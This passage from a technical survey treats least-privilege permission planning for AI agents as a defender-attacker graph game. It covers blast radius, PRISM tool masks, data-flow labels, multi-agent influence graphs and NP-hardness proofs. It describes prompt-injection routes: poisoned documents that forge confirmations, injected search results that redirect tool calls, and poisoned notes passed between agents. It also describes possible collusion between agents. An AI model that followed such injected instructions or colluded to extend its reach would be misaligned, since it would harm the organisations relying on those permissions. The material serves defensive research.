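| Removals needed to eliminate all the shortest attack paths, using the double-oracle algorithm | About 8 | At most 2 |
| Removals needed with GoodHound's ranking | About 600 | About 29 |

Only about 0.02% of the university's ordinary users, or about six out of 30,000, had any path to Domain Admins. With so few starting points and such narrow bottlenecks, the exact problem is small, and a minimum cut may well fit the budget. The older generators made this type of network look harder than it is and careful planning look more valuable than it is.

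However, one university can't represent all organisations. Ngo cites a 2025 report in which about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had a path to Tier 0, the group of accounts and machines with the highest privileges. Tier 0 is a broader target than Domain Admins, but the difference from the university is still very large. In such a network, removing the nodes that can't reach the target would leave most of the graph.

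Nguyen and colleagues also tried Guo and colleagues' integer program and approximate method for lotteries. Both ran on a generated network with 100,000 nodes, where they left attacker success rates of 0.149 and 0.093. On the university network and ADSynth's realistic one, both stopped with an error in the graph setup. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the method fails on more realistic graphs, but the error doesn't show this. The integer program's constraints are valid for any directed graph, and a less tree-like graph would only make the program larger. Because of the error, though, the fastest results in the earlier table aren't backed by a successful test on a real network.

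Neither comparison with a university network includes that network's treewidth or number of chains, so its resemblance to a tree remains an assumption. There is reason to doubt it, because Guo and colleagues included only group memberships, administrative rights and sessions, whereas Zhang and colleagues count at least 12 types of edge in a real attack graph. Each further type, such as the right to reset someone's password, can give a node a second outgoing edge and so create another splitting node. This problem affects the double-oracle algorithm less, because that algorithm never uses the tree structure.

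Choosing blockable edges at random is a separate weakness. If each edge is blockable with probability 0.2, independently of the others, a six-step path has no blockable edge with probability 0.8⁶, or 0.26. Real refusals probably cluster, since a team that needs a right on one server is likely to need it on similar servers, and this could make unblockable paths more common. Once the attacker's best path is unblockable, no exact algorithm can lower the success rate further. Zhang and colleagues expect such paths to be rare and regard them as a sign of a security problem that the administrator should fix.

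Ngo's method plans without a list of blockable edges. The software shows an administrator one complete attack path at a time, and the administrator picks an edge on it to remove. This continues until no path is left or the administrator has answered a set number of these questions. The software chooses paths to minimize the expected number of questions. Finding the best order of questions is #P-hard, and Ngo's exact algorithm can handle only some of the test networks. For the others, Ngo developed an approximation algorithm and several heuristics. In a second version, the administrator judges a single edge, and the software applies the answer to every edge with the same features.

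## Drawing an agent's permissions as a graph

The algorithms described so far take access away from accounts that already have it. An organisation that sets up its own agent makes a similar decision when it chooses which hosts, credentials and tools the agent may use. Each term of the blocking game has a rough counterpart:

| Blocking game | Agent's permissions |
|---|---|
| Node | A host, credential or tool |
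| Edge from one node to another | What the agent gets from the first lets it use the second |
| Blocked edge | A host, credential or tool that the organisation withholds |
| Entry node | A compromised tool, or the tool that returned a poisoned document |
| Target | Every tool that could do serious harm |
| Budget | Work that the agent can no longer do |
| Attacker's success rate | Blast radius |

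*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as everything a single mistake or compromise can affect before the agent needs a fresh authorisation. The radius depends on the agent's credentials, file permissions and network routes, the tools it can call, and any service that will act for it. Telling the agent in its prompt to avoid a tool does not shrink the radius, because the agent can still call it.

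The budget changes the most. An administrator who revokes rights one by one is limited by time, but an organisation can withhold a thousand tools from a new agent as easily as one. It is limited instead by the work it needs the agent to do. In the maintenance example from Stackelberg planning, the defender could likewise revoke any number of rights as long as somebody could still maintain each system.

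Withholding a tool removes a node and all its edges. The defender can model this as blocking a single edge by representing each tool as two nodes, one for incoming calls and one for outgoing results, joined by that edge. In practice, a whole tool may be too large a unit to block. One command-line program can make both harmless reads and destructive requests. Withholding the program stops both, while giving the agent a read-only credential stops only the destructive requests, so the defender partly decides what the nodes are.

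### Where the fit is poor

An administrator starts with a network full of edges, whereas an agent normally starts with no permissions and the organisation adds those the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can do this separately for each task because the task arrives as text. If the defender plans the whole set of permissions at once, the starting point makes no mathematical difference, because choosing which permissions to grant from a catalogue also determines which to withhold. The starting point does matter after an oversight, because a right that an administrator overlooks stays open, whereas a permission that nobody added stays closed and somebody notices when the task fails.

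Many real agents, though, start with far too much access. They often find their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM* that the usual software then offers the agent every tool on every connected server. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Planning for such systems means removing access, as in the blocking game.

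An organisation can also grant permissions while the agent works, whereas the defender in a Stackelberg game commits once. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes software that has a record of what each tool requires and achieves. The software finds the sequence of tools with the lowest total weight that completes the task, giving risky tools extra weight, and hides a risky tool until a trusted source confirms that the agent may use it. For example, an email tool can stay hidden until the user has confirmed the recipient. This protection fails if a poisoned document can forge the confirmation. The shortest-path search here plans the agent's work rather than the attack.

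Tools that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination, a danger that Iyer and Babu admit their risk labels miss. In an example from *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each call, but the salaries should have stayed inside the company. Blocking any of these steps would also stop legitimate work, such as emailing a summary of the benchmarks alone.

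Jiang and colleagues therefore label each piece of data with the places it may go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where every piece may go, so the agent can show the summary to the user but can't email it. This closes one path while leaving all its edges open, which a defender in the blocking game can't do. In tests with five models, the labeling lowered the attack success rate from 25–68% to 0–4.8%. Its success depends on the quality of the labels, however, and in one comparison expert-written labels blocked every attack while naive ones blocked 27.3%.

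The agent is the hardest part to draw because it carries information from one tool to the next in its own text. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate graphs of who delegated authority to whom and where information can flow. An edge in an Active Directory graph means control, while an edge between two tools usually means that information can pass between them. A mailbox belongs in both graphs because the agent needs permission to read it and its messages may contain an attacker's instructions.

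Such flows are hard to observe. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites a confidential patient note so thoroughly that none of its original phrases remain. In another case, a poisoned search result changes which tool the agent calls next. In a third, the agent stores a financial forecast in its memory and puts it in a report three days later.

A cautious defender can draw an edge from the agent to every tool it may call and an edge back from every tool that returns a result. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) adds such edges as the calls happen. If the defender draws them all in advance, every granted tool can reach every other through the agent. This matches the warning in *MCP-38* (2026) that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its loaded tools.

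### How PRISM draws the edges

PRISM, the system that Luo and colleagues built, uses a finer graph with edges directly from tool to tool. They assume that the attacker can plant instructions in at least one source the agent reads, and that the agent can't call a tool it lacks. PRISM adds an edge from one tool to another under either of two rules:

- The first tool's declared output contains a field of a type that the second tool requires. A tool that returns a file path, for instance, gets an edge to a tool that needs one.
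- In trial runs with full access, text from the first tool's output reappears word for word in the input of a later call to the second, more often than a set threshold. This rule is meant to catch credentials, such as an access token that the agent reads in a file and then uses to log in.

A mask m is a list of ones and zeros that marks each tool as granted or withheld. If the attack starts at a granted tool e, the blast radius is

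BR(m, e) = (high-risk tools reachable from e through granted tools) / (all high-risk tools)

where a high-risk tool is one that can do irreversible damage or leak data. The attacker picks the entry tool with the largest blast radius, and the defender picks the mask that makes this largest value as small as possible:

minimise, over all masks m that leave the agent useful enough, the maximum of BR(m, e) over all granted tools e

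Suppose Ana's agent has to tidy a folder and email her a summary. In the catalogue, the tool that lists files is harmless, and the four that move files, delete files, run commands and send email are high-risk. The agent needs the listing and email tools, plus either the moving tool or the command tool to move the files. The listing tool supplies file paths to the moving, deleting and command tools, and the command tool's output can supply an email address to the email tool.

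| Tools granted | High-risk tools reached from the worst entry | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| List files, move files, send email | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| List files, run commands, send email | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| All five | 4 of 4 | 100% |

The graph shows a difference between the first two masks that counting tools would not show, since both grant three tools, two of them high-risk. The difference is that an attack that starts with the file list can reach the email tool only through the command tool.

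If the graph put the agent in the middle, the first two masks would both have a blast radius of 50%, since a poisoned file name could contain a direct instruction to send an email. Luo and colleagues have some evidence for their finer graph. Across 200 random combinations of mask and entry, it included 93.8% of the tools that the attack reached, plus an average of 0.7 tools that the attack did not reach. In all seven misses, the agent passed on a credential in natural language. But these results show only how far the tested attacks spread, and an attacker who knows which tools the agent has could write instructions that name a distant tool directly.

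### Testing whether a task needs a tool

The defender also has to know which masks leave the agent useful. Records of past use can make a tool look necessary when it isn't. Luo and colleagues describe an assistant with 47 tools, whose job includes finding a failed software release in the logs and filing a bug report. In 31% of runs with full access, the assistant searched the logs with a command-line tool, so a defender who relied on counts of past calls would mark that tool as necessary.

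PRISM instead removes the tool in a sandbox, a simulated environment that it resets before each run, and checks whether the agent still completes the task. Without the command-line tool, the assistant read copies of the logs in cloud storage and succeeded about as often as before. Without the tool that reads cloud files, its success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.05.

A tool's necessity for a task, given a set S of other tools, is

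P(success with S and the tool) − P(success with S alone)

The answer depends on S. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) uses 544 scenarios with six tools each, any one of which can complete the task. While the agent has all six, removing one should make no difference, so each has a necessity of about zero, but removing all six makes the task impossible. Leaving the extra tools in place is risky because agents use them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

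Testing every set of tools would take too many runs, so PRISM trains a model to predict the success rate for any task and mask. It has 512 sandbox runs for each benchmark (a standard collection of test tasks). It uses them mainly to test masks for which the model's predictions are still uncertain and which grant few tools, many of them high-risk. The training also favours models that predict that an extra tool never lowers the success rate. Luo and colleagues concede that this is sometimes false, because a longer list of options can mislead the agent.

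PRISM's model was 88.7% accurate on masks that removed one or two tools and 81.4% accurate on masks that kept only 20–40% of the tools. The final masks keep about 22% of the tools, so PRISM relies on its model in the range where it is less accurate.

### What the game adds

PRISM groups tasks into roles, about seven on average, because administrators could hardly review a separate mask for every task. A second model assigns each new task to a role based on the task's description. When the model's choice between two roles is uncertain, the agent gets only the tools they share and must request any others from the user. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

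For each role, PRISM then uses a generative flow network to search for masks with a small blast radius. This neural network builds a mask tool by tool and produces good masks more often than bad ones. PRISM gives the administrator several candidates. For the bug-report task, one candidate let the assistant comment on existing reports instead of creating new ones.

Luo and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks with 325 tasks and 160 tools in total. They also removed or replaced one part at a time:

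| Version | Task success | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 100% |
| Complete system | 78.2% | 15.9% |
| Greedy search instead of the flow network | 77.4% | 18.6% |
| No game layer | 77.8% | 27.3% |
| Records of past use instead of removal tests | 69.5% | 31.2% |

The complete system reduced task success by 1.2 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The game layer reduced the blast radius from 27.3% to 15.9% without lowering task success. However, the blast radius is calculated from the same graph that the game layer uses to choose masks, so an error in the graph would make the result look better than it is. A more independent test used 486 prompt-injection attacks from one of the benchmarks. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of the attacks with full access and in 6.1% with the complete system. This test doesn't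 show how much of the improvement came from the game layer.

In this game, the tolerance ε serves as the budget. A mask qualifies if its predicted success rate for the role is at least 1 − ε. When the researchers raised ε from 0.22 to 0.38, task success fell by 2.7 percentage points, from 79.1% to 76.4%, and the blast radius fell by about a third, from 21.8% to 14.2%.

### What makes the outer problem hard

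The attacker's problem is easy to solve, since a graph search from each granted tool finds the worst entry. Luo and colleagues remark that the defender's outer problem is "generally hard to solve exactly", but they don't prove this for their own problem and instead cite two works on a different kind of game.

In that game, a defender assigns guards to targets at random, and the attacker sees the probabilities and attacks one target. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) gives a polynomial-time method for finding the defender's optimal strategy when each guard protects a single target. The problem becomes NP-hard if each guard protects a pair of targets, as an air marshal does on an outbound and a return flight, and the guards differ in which pairs they can take. If the guards are interchangeable, the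 version with pairs can also be solved in polynomial time.

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys the same family of games, in which the outcome usually depends only on which target the attacker chose and whether it was guarded. It lists games about blocking an attacker's plan separately, as a newer application. Neither work covers a defender who chooses tools for an agent that has to stay useful.

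Luo and colleagues also don't compare their masks with an exact optimum, so the gap between 15.9% and the best possible radius is unknown. Such comparisons are feasible on small problems. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) computed the exact Stackelberg optimum for 27 combinations of attack graph and budget, and used it to judge defences proposed by language models.

PRISM's problem can be hard only if some tools can replace others or the organisation may give up some tasks. Granting another tool can never reduce the blast radius, because the attacker keeps every existing route and may gain new ones. An organisation that cared only about the radius would therefore grant nothing. If the agent had to complete every task and each task needed a known, fixed list of tools, the organisation would grant exactly those tools. Neither case requires a search, however complicated the graph is. With substitutes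 or optional tasks, the organisation has a real choice to make, and the difficulty of that choice depends on the pattern of substitutes and tasks.

For the assistant with 47 tools, a computer may be able to check every possible set of permissions, because only 21 of the tools are high-risk. If a hijacked agent can call any tool it has, the 26 harmless ones add nothing to the blast radius, so the defender can grant them all. That leaves 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, sets of high-risk tools to score with the learned model. The search could be larger on PRISM's own graph, because a harmless tool can link two dangerous ones.

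Measuring the real success rates would take far longer. A single run only shows success or failure, so estimating a success rate near 78% to within two percentage points takes about 1,650 runs. PRISM's runs took about 25 seconds each. With 32 sandboxes working in parallel, testing one set of tools would take about 22 minutes, and testing all 2.1 million sets would take almost 90 years. Better experimental designs would greatly reduce this time, but they would infer most of the success rates instead of measuring them.

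An exact search with the learned model would therefore find the best mask for the model, which may not be the best for the agent. A thorough search could even do harm, because it tends to find the masks whose usefulness the model overestimates. The tests by Luo and colleagues also suggest that knowledge of the tools matters more than the quality of the search. Replacing the flow network with greedy search raised the blast radius by 2.7 percentage points, while replacing the removal tests with records of past use raised it by 15.3 points and reduced task success far more. Both searches are heuristics, though, and could both have missed a much better mask.

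### Influence between agents

PRISM plans for one agent at a time. When an organisation runs several, an agent can affect systems its own permissions don't cover. If Ana's agent can write to a shared folder that Omar's agent reads, a poisoned note can pass from her agent to his and affect whatever his agent controls.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses an influence graph whose nodes are agents. An edge from one agent to another requires a meeting, meaning that the first can write to a resource the second can read, or the two can message each other directly. Parisel treats direct messages as influence in both directions because a reply can also carry instructions.

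The agents' permissions must also reach far enough across the organisation. For a shared resource, Parisel takes everything the first agent can write and everything the second can read, and finds the two items that are furthest apart. The distance between two items is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both, with the whole organisation at depth zero. F is a number from one to two that rises with the sensitivity of the items. An edge exists if the distance reaches a threshold that the organisation sets.

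In Parisel's invented example, a Finance agent can write to the wire transfer system and to a signing queue. A second agent reads the queue and an Engineering file called the release manifest. Finance and Engineering belong to the same division, at depth one, and F is 1.75, so the distance between the transfers and the manifest is 1.75/8, or about 0.219. This equals the example's threshold, so there is an edge. Approvals in the queue also unlock the manifest. The first agent can therefore both influence the second and approve its access, which Parisel counts as possible collusion. Each agent's permissions stay within the individual limit, so reviewing each agent separately would miss the problem.

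An agent's effective autonomy is the set of all actions available to it or to any agent it can reach in the influence graph. Parisel limits how far apart these actions may be, requires the organisation to approve every edge, and checks for collusion. These steps screen permissions as written. An edge means that the permissions would allow one agent to influence another, not that data has passed between them or that one can command the other. Each edge in a path may depend on a different resource, so the same information may not be able to travel the whole path.

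The test can also miss real influence, because the threshold excludes short edges. Suppose a Finance agent writes to a Finance queue, a second agent reads that queue and writes to an Engineering queue, and an Engineering agent reads the second queue. Neither meeting spans a large distance, because the middle agent itself connects Finance to Engineering. With the thresholds from Parisel's example, the graph has no edges and the middle agent is within its individual limit, yet a poisoned message can travel from the Finance agent to the Engineering agent. Setting the threshold to zero would reveal this path but also flag every trivial meeting for approval.

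The calculation is fast because it only checks permissions that somebody has already chosen. For n agents with m permissions each, it compares at most n(n − 1)m² pairs of permissions, or about 25 million for 100 agents with 50 permissions each, and then runs ordinary graph searches. If the check fails, the organisation has to revise the permissions and run it again, and Parisel gives no method for finding the best revision.

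## Which forms of permission planning are easy and which are hard

An organisation can check a given set of permissions quickly, but finding the best set may be easy or NP-hard. The difficulty depends on what the organisation can change, such as the agent's tasks, the permissions it uses for them or the links between machines. To prove a planning problem hard, it is enough to rewrite every instance of a known hard problem as an instance of the planning problem, as the clique proof did for the random-entry game. The table at the end marks which of the proofs below come from published work and which are worked out here.

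### Fixed needs and priced links

If the agent must do all its tasks and each task needs a fixed set of permissions, the organisation grants the union of those sets. A graph search from the agent's entry node shows whether the agent can reach anything sensitive with these permissions. If it can, no grant that covers all the tasks is safe, because every such grant includes these permissions.

For example, Ana's agent has to log in to the finance server to file invoices. If that server stores a credential for payroll, the search finds a route from the laptop through the server to payroll. The organisation can then remove a link, find another way to file invoices or give up the task.

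Choosing which links to remove is easy if every link is either necessary or has a weight, such as the hours of work its removal would cause. Suppose a second route to payroll runs through a wiki server.

| Link | Price of removal |
|---|---|
| Laptop to finance server | Necessary |
| Finance server to payroll | 2 hours |
| Laptop to wiki server | 1 hour |
| Wiki server to payroll | 3 hours |

If the necessary link has infinite weight, the minimum cut removes the finance server's credential and the agent's login to the wiki server, which have a total weight of three hours.

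Choosing which tasks to give up is also easy if each permission adds a fixed amount of risk. Suppose sorting support tickets saves six hours a month and needs the mailbox and the ticket system, while drafting replies saves three hours and needs only the mailbox. The organisation treats the mailbox's risk as equivalent to four hours and the ticket system's as equivalent to one. Drafting alone is worth 3 − 4 = −1 hours and sorting alone 6 − 5 = 1, but the two together are worth 9 − 5 = 4, because they share the mailbox and its risk is counted only once.

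Operations researchers call this choice project selection and solve it with a minimum cut. They draw an edge from a source to each task, weighted by the task's value, and an edge from each permission to a sink, weighted by the penalty for granting it. Edges that cannot be cut connect each task to the permissions it needs. For each task, every cut must therefore remove either the task's edge, which means losing its value, or the edges of all the permissions it needs, which means accepting their penalties.

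### Several permissions that would do

A task may need certain operations without needing any particular permission. Vendors offer a catalogue of named permissions, called scopes, and several scopes may authorise the same operation. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found that 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar can each be authorised by more than one scope. For instance, an agent can read a calendar's description with either of two read-only scopes.

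Suppose a task needs six operations and the catalogue has three scopes:

| Scope | Operations it authorises |
|---|---|
| Read everything | 1 (read mail), 3 (read calendar), 5 (read files) |
| Write everything | 2 (send mail), 4 (create events), 6 (save files) |
| Mail and calendar | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

A greedy planner takes the scope that authorises the most missing operations, here the one for mail and calendar. Operations 5 and 6 are still missing and no single scope authorises both, so the planner ends up with all three scopes, although "read everything" and "write everything" would have been enough.

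Finding the fewest scopes that authorise every operation a task needs is a set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. Every instance of set cover can also be written as a permission problem, with elements as operations and sets as scopes, so finding the fewest scopes is NP-hard. If no scope authorises more than d of the needed operations, greedy planning uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times the minimum number of scopes, or about 3.6 times for d = 20. Dinur and Steurer proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln n for n operations, for any ε above zero, so none can do much better than greedy planning in general.

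The number of scopes is a poor measure of risk, since one scope can authorise far more than another. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, instead compares grants by their footprint, the set of all operations they authorise. Finding the smallest footprint that is sufficient for the task is also NP-hard. The set cover construction shows this if each scope also authorises one extra operation that the task doesn't need and no other scope authorises. A sufficient grant's footprint then contains every needed operation plus one extra operation per scope in the grant, so the grant with the fewest scopes has the smallest footprint.

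Zhu and colleagues point out that picking the narrowest scope for each operation can authorise more operations than necessary. Suppose a task needs two operations. Each has its own scope, which also authorises two unneeded operations, while a third scope authorises both needed operations and two unneeded ones. The two separate scopes are the narrowest, but together they authorise six operations, while the third scope authorises only four.

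MiniScope therefore uses an integer program. Each scope has a variable that is 1 if the agent gets it and 0 if not, and the agent must get at least one scope that authorises each planned operation. The program adds up the number of operations each chosen scope authorises and minimises that total. The total can differ from the footprint because it counts an operation twice if two chosen scopes authorise it. For example, two scopes of four operations each, with three in common, have a total of eight but authorise only five different operations. Given a choice between those two scopes and a single scope of six operations, the program would select the single scope, even though its footprint is larger.

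When a new task arrives, MiniScope keeps the scopes it has already granted and adds as little as possible to cover the rest. This can repeat the greedy mistake. In the six-operation example, an agent that at first needs only mail and calendar gets the scope for those. When it later needs to read and save files as well, it needs both other scopes, which make the first one superfluous. The organisation can avoid the excess by planning from scratch for each task.

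A single task usually needs few operations, so an exact answer is quick to find. A program can go through the scopes one at a time and record, for each subset of the needed operations, the lowest-weight set of scopes found so far that covers it. With 15 operations and 100 scopes, this takes about 2¹⁵ × 100, or 3.3 million, steps. The method works if the total weight of a set of scopes is the sum of their individual weights.

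### One credential that opens many links

If a monitoring account can log in to forty servers, disabling it closes forty links at once. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) studied this kind of removal. Each edge in its graphs is named after an attack technique, and disabling a technique removes every edge with that name. Theorists now call this problem minimum label cut. Each edge has a label, and the defender wants the fewest labels whose removal separates the entry from the target. If every edge has a different label, the problem is an ordinary minimum cut.

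Three routes to payroll might depend on these credentials:

| Route from the laptop to payroll | Credentials it needs |
|---|---|
| Through the backup server | Backup, monitoring |
| Through the build server | Monitoring, deployment |
| Through the log server | Monitoring |

An ordinary minimum cut would remove three links, one from each route, but revoking the monitoring credential closes all three routes.

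The example follows the construction Jha and colleagues used to prove the problem NP-hard. They started from the hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set on a list. Each set becomes a separate route with one link per member, labelled with the member's name. Revoking a label closes exactly the routes whose sets contain it, so the smallest hitting set is also the smallest label cut. Hitting set is set cover with the roles of sets and elements reversed.

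The translation also works in the other direction, since a label cut has to hit the set of labels on every route. But a small network can have a huge number of routes. A network with 30 stages in a row and a choice of two credentials at each has 2³⁰ routes, or about a billion. The greedy method of Jha and colleagues repeatedly removes the label that lies on the most routes, and its approximation factor grows with the logarithm of the number of routes. For this network the factor is about 21, although revoking both credentials at any one stage would block every route.

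If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can match the guarantee for set cover. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (Zhang and Tang, 2019) reports that, under this assumption, the factor such methods can't guarantee grows faster than any power of log n, where n is the input size, but more slowly than any power of n. This contradicts a survey, *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (Xu and Faragó, 2019), which lists a guarantee of 1 + ln q for q labels, derived from set cover. The derivation is flawed because the set cover guarantee depends on the number of routes, which can be exponential in q.

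The best known algorithms have two stages, which Zhang (2020), in *Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem*, explains. Suppose the network has 1,000 nodes and the best plan revokes eight credentials. (The algorithm doesn't know this number, so it tries every possibility.)

1. As long as there is a route of at most 50 links, the algorithm revokes every credential on it. These routes share no credentials, so the best plan must revoke at least one for each. There are therefore at most eight such routes, and this stage revokes at most 400 credentials.
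2. All remaining routes are longer than 50 links. A network of 1,000 nodes has room for only a limited number of such routes without common links, so an ordinary minimum cut finds a set of links to close, in the order of 400.

A guarantee of at most several hundred credentials is of little use when eight would be enough. In general, the guaranteed number can exceed the smallest sufficient number by a factor of about n^(2/3) divided by the cube root of that smallest number. Zhang extended the method to credentials with different weights, with a factor of about n^(2/3).

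Short routes help much more. If no route has more than six links, the first stage alone closes every route and revokes at most six times the minimum number of credentials. An exact search is also practical if a few revocations are enough. For five revocations, branching on one open route at a time, as with edge blocking, takes at most 6⁵ (7,776) cases.

A tree-like network helps much less here than with edge blocking. Fellows, Guo and Kanj proved that label cut is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of revoked labels, even in networks of small treewidth. W[2]-hardness is at least as strong a sign of intractability as W[1]-hardness. Dynamic programming on a tree decomposition relies on finishing one part of the network before moving to the next, but a shared credential links distant parts.

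It also helps if each credential opens only a few links. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) study which permissions to revoke after one of several cooperating agents has gone wrong. They show that if no credential opens more than f links, a minimum cut gives a plan within a factor of f of the optimum, where each link has the weight of its lowest-weight credential. An exact answer may still be hard to find. In *Minimum Label k-Cut on Planar Graphs*, Wang and Wang (2026) prove that the related problem of splitting a network into at least k pieces is W[1]-hard with respect to k, even if each label appears at most twice.

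Zhan and colleagues also give an integer program that is always exact, though its solver may start from a poor bound. Suppose one credential opens all ten links on the only route. The program has one constraint per link, and in its fractional version, revoking a tenth of the credential satisfies all ten constraints. This gives a bound of 0.1, while the true answer is one. A stronger version counts each credential only once per route. Zhang and Tang proved that even this version's fractional answer can be too low by a factor that grows almost as fast as the cube root of the number of links.

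The organisation can avoid the problem by giving each agent its own credential, so that all the links a credential opens start at the same agent. The planner can then insert a node between the agent and these links, and give the edge leading to that node the weight assigned to revoking the credential. Cutting that edge has the same effect as revoking the credential, so a minimum cut is exact again. Zhan and colleagues prove that this works whenever any two revocations at a node remove sets of links that are nested or don't overlap. For instance, pausing an agent removes all its links, including those that depend on one credential. If the sets overlap in other ways, the problem is as hard as set cover even at a single node.

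If a few shared credentials have to stay, the planner can compute a minimum cut for every combination of keeping and revoking them. Twelve shared credentials require 4,096 minimum cuts.

### Attacks that need a combination

Some attacks need several permissions at once. An accounts agent might be dangerous with any of these combinations:

- creating suppliers and approving payments
- changing bank details and approving payments
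- reading customer records and sending external email
- reading customer records and posting to websites

The organisation has to withhold at least one permission from each dangerous combination. Withholding "approving payments" and "reading customer records" blocks all four. Finding the fewest permissions to withhold is the hitting set problem again, because any list of sets could be a list of dangerous combinations. It is therefore NP-hard.

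An ordinary attack path is also a combination, because the attacker needs every edge on it. A minimum cut therefore solves a hitting set problem too, but the max-flow min-cut theorem makes this one easy. The theorem does not extend to arbitrary combinations of permissions.

Small combinations of permissions make planning easier, as short routes do. If no combination has more than d permissions, the planner can find a set to withhold that is at most d times the minimum size. An exact search for k permissions to withhold needs at most dᵏ cases, which is 243 when combinations have up to three permissions and five are withheld.

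Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes policy rules that prohibit certain combinations of permissions. If a planner knows exactly which permissions each task needs, it only has to check whether the union of those permissions contains a prohibited combination. But if tasks can use alternative permissions, even deciding whether a safe and sufficient grant exists is NP-complete, as in the earlier example where either Ana or Omar has to maintain each system.

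### Tasks that are safe only apart

In project selection, tasks can only become more worthwhile together. They become less worthwhile together when one task needs a link into a shared server and another needs a link out of it. Suppose an agent on Ana's laptop has five tasks. Each involves logging in to one server from the laptop and a scheduled job on another server that connects to payroll. The agent itself must not be able to reach payroll.

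| Task | Laptop agent logs in to | Scheduled job connects to payroll from |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Server 1 | Server 5 |
| Expenses | Server 2 | Server 1 |
| Timesheets | Server 3 | Server 2 |
| Bonuses | Server 4 | Server 3 |
| Refunds | Server 5 | Server 4 |

Each task is safe by itself. But if one account has the permissions for both invoices and expenses, the agent can log in to server 1 and connect to payroll from there. Each task conflicts in this way with the next one, and refunds also conflict with invoices. The organisation can therefore keep at most two of the five tasks, such as invoices and timesheets.

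Any pattern of conflicts between pairs of tasks can arise. Suppose the vertices of an ordinary graph are tasks, and each edge {u, v} has its own server. Task u needs the link from the laptop to that server, and task v needs the link from the server to payroll, so together they open a path. No task needs both links of the same server, so no task opens a path alone. A set of tasks is therefore safe exactly when no edge joins two of them.

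Keeping the most tasks is thus equivalent to the maximum independent set problem, which means finding the largest group in which no two members conflict. The problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of tasks kept. Håstad and Zuckerman also showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of even n^0.99 for n tasks.

If the organisation counts the tasks it gives up instead, the problem becomes vertex cover, which has an approximation factor of two. The method also works for tasks of different value:

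1. Find a conflict between two tasks that both have some value left.
2. Subtract the smaller of the two remaining values from both.
3. Repeat until every conflict includes a task with no value left, and give up the tasks whose value has run out.

Each subtraction of x uses up 2x of value in total, while any safe plan has to give up at least x. The method's plan therefore loses at most twice as much value as necessary. In the five-task example, where all tasks have the same value, the method might pick the conflict between invoices and expenses and then the one between timesheets and bonuses. It would then give up four tasks when giving up three is enough, so it would keep one task instead of two.

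The problem is a special case of label cut. Each link is labeled with the task that needs it, and every route has two links. Xu and Faragó concluded from earlier work on vertex cover that label cut with such short routes is NP-hard to approximate within a factor below √2. The 2026 proof for vertex cover raises this limit to two, the factor the method above achieves.

The conflicts are easy to resolve if each task uses only one kind of link. Suppose some tasks only log in to servers from the laptop and others only connect from servers to payroll. Every conflict is then between a login task and a payroll task. The planner can draw an edge from a source to each login task and from each payroll task to a sink, weighted by the task's value. An edge that cannot be cut then joins each login task to every payroll task it conflicts with. A minimum cut identifies the tasks to drop for the least loss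 of value. An organisation that can split its mixed tasks in two may get an exact answer this way.

### Agents with different forbidden targets

Suppose a finance agent may use payroll but must not reach the source code, while an engineering agent may use the source code but must not reach payroll. If the organisation merged both agents into one entry node and both systems into one target, separating the two would also bar each agent from the system it needs. The organisation instead has to separate each agent from only its forbidden system, by cutting links that both agents share. With k such pairs of agent and system, this is the directed multicut problem.

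A simple method computes a minimum cut for each pair separately and removes all the links in those cuts. Any solution must separate every pair, so each cut is at most as large as the best overall plan, and the cuts for k pairs together are at most k times as large. The method can reach this limit. If both agents reach the servers through one gateway, removing the one link behind the gateway separates both pairs, but the separate calculations might instead remove two links, one from each agent to the gateway.

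Lee proved that for any fixed number of pairs k, where k is at least two, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor below k. Like Lee's result on path lengths, this result now depends only on P ≠ NP. A company that wants to keep its test and production servers apart in both directions has two pairs. Computing one minimum cut for each direction gives a factor of two, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee better. If the number of pairs grows with the network, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a factor of any fixed power of log n. The best method that Lee cites for that case has a factor of roughly n^(11/23), which is about 27 for 1,000 nodes.

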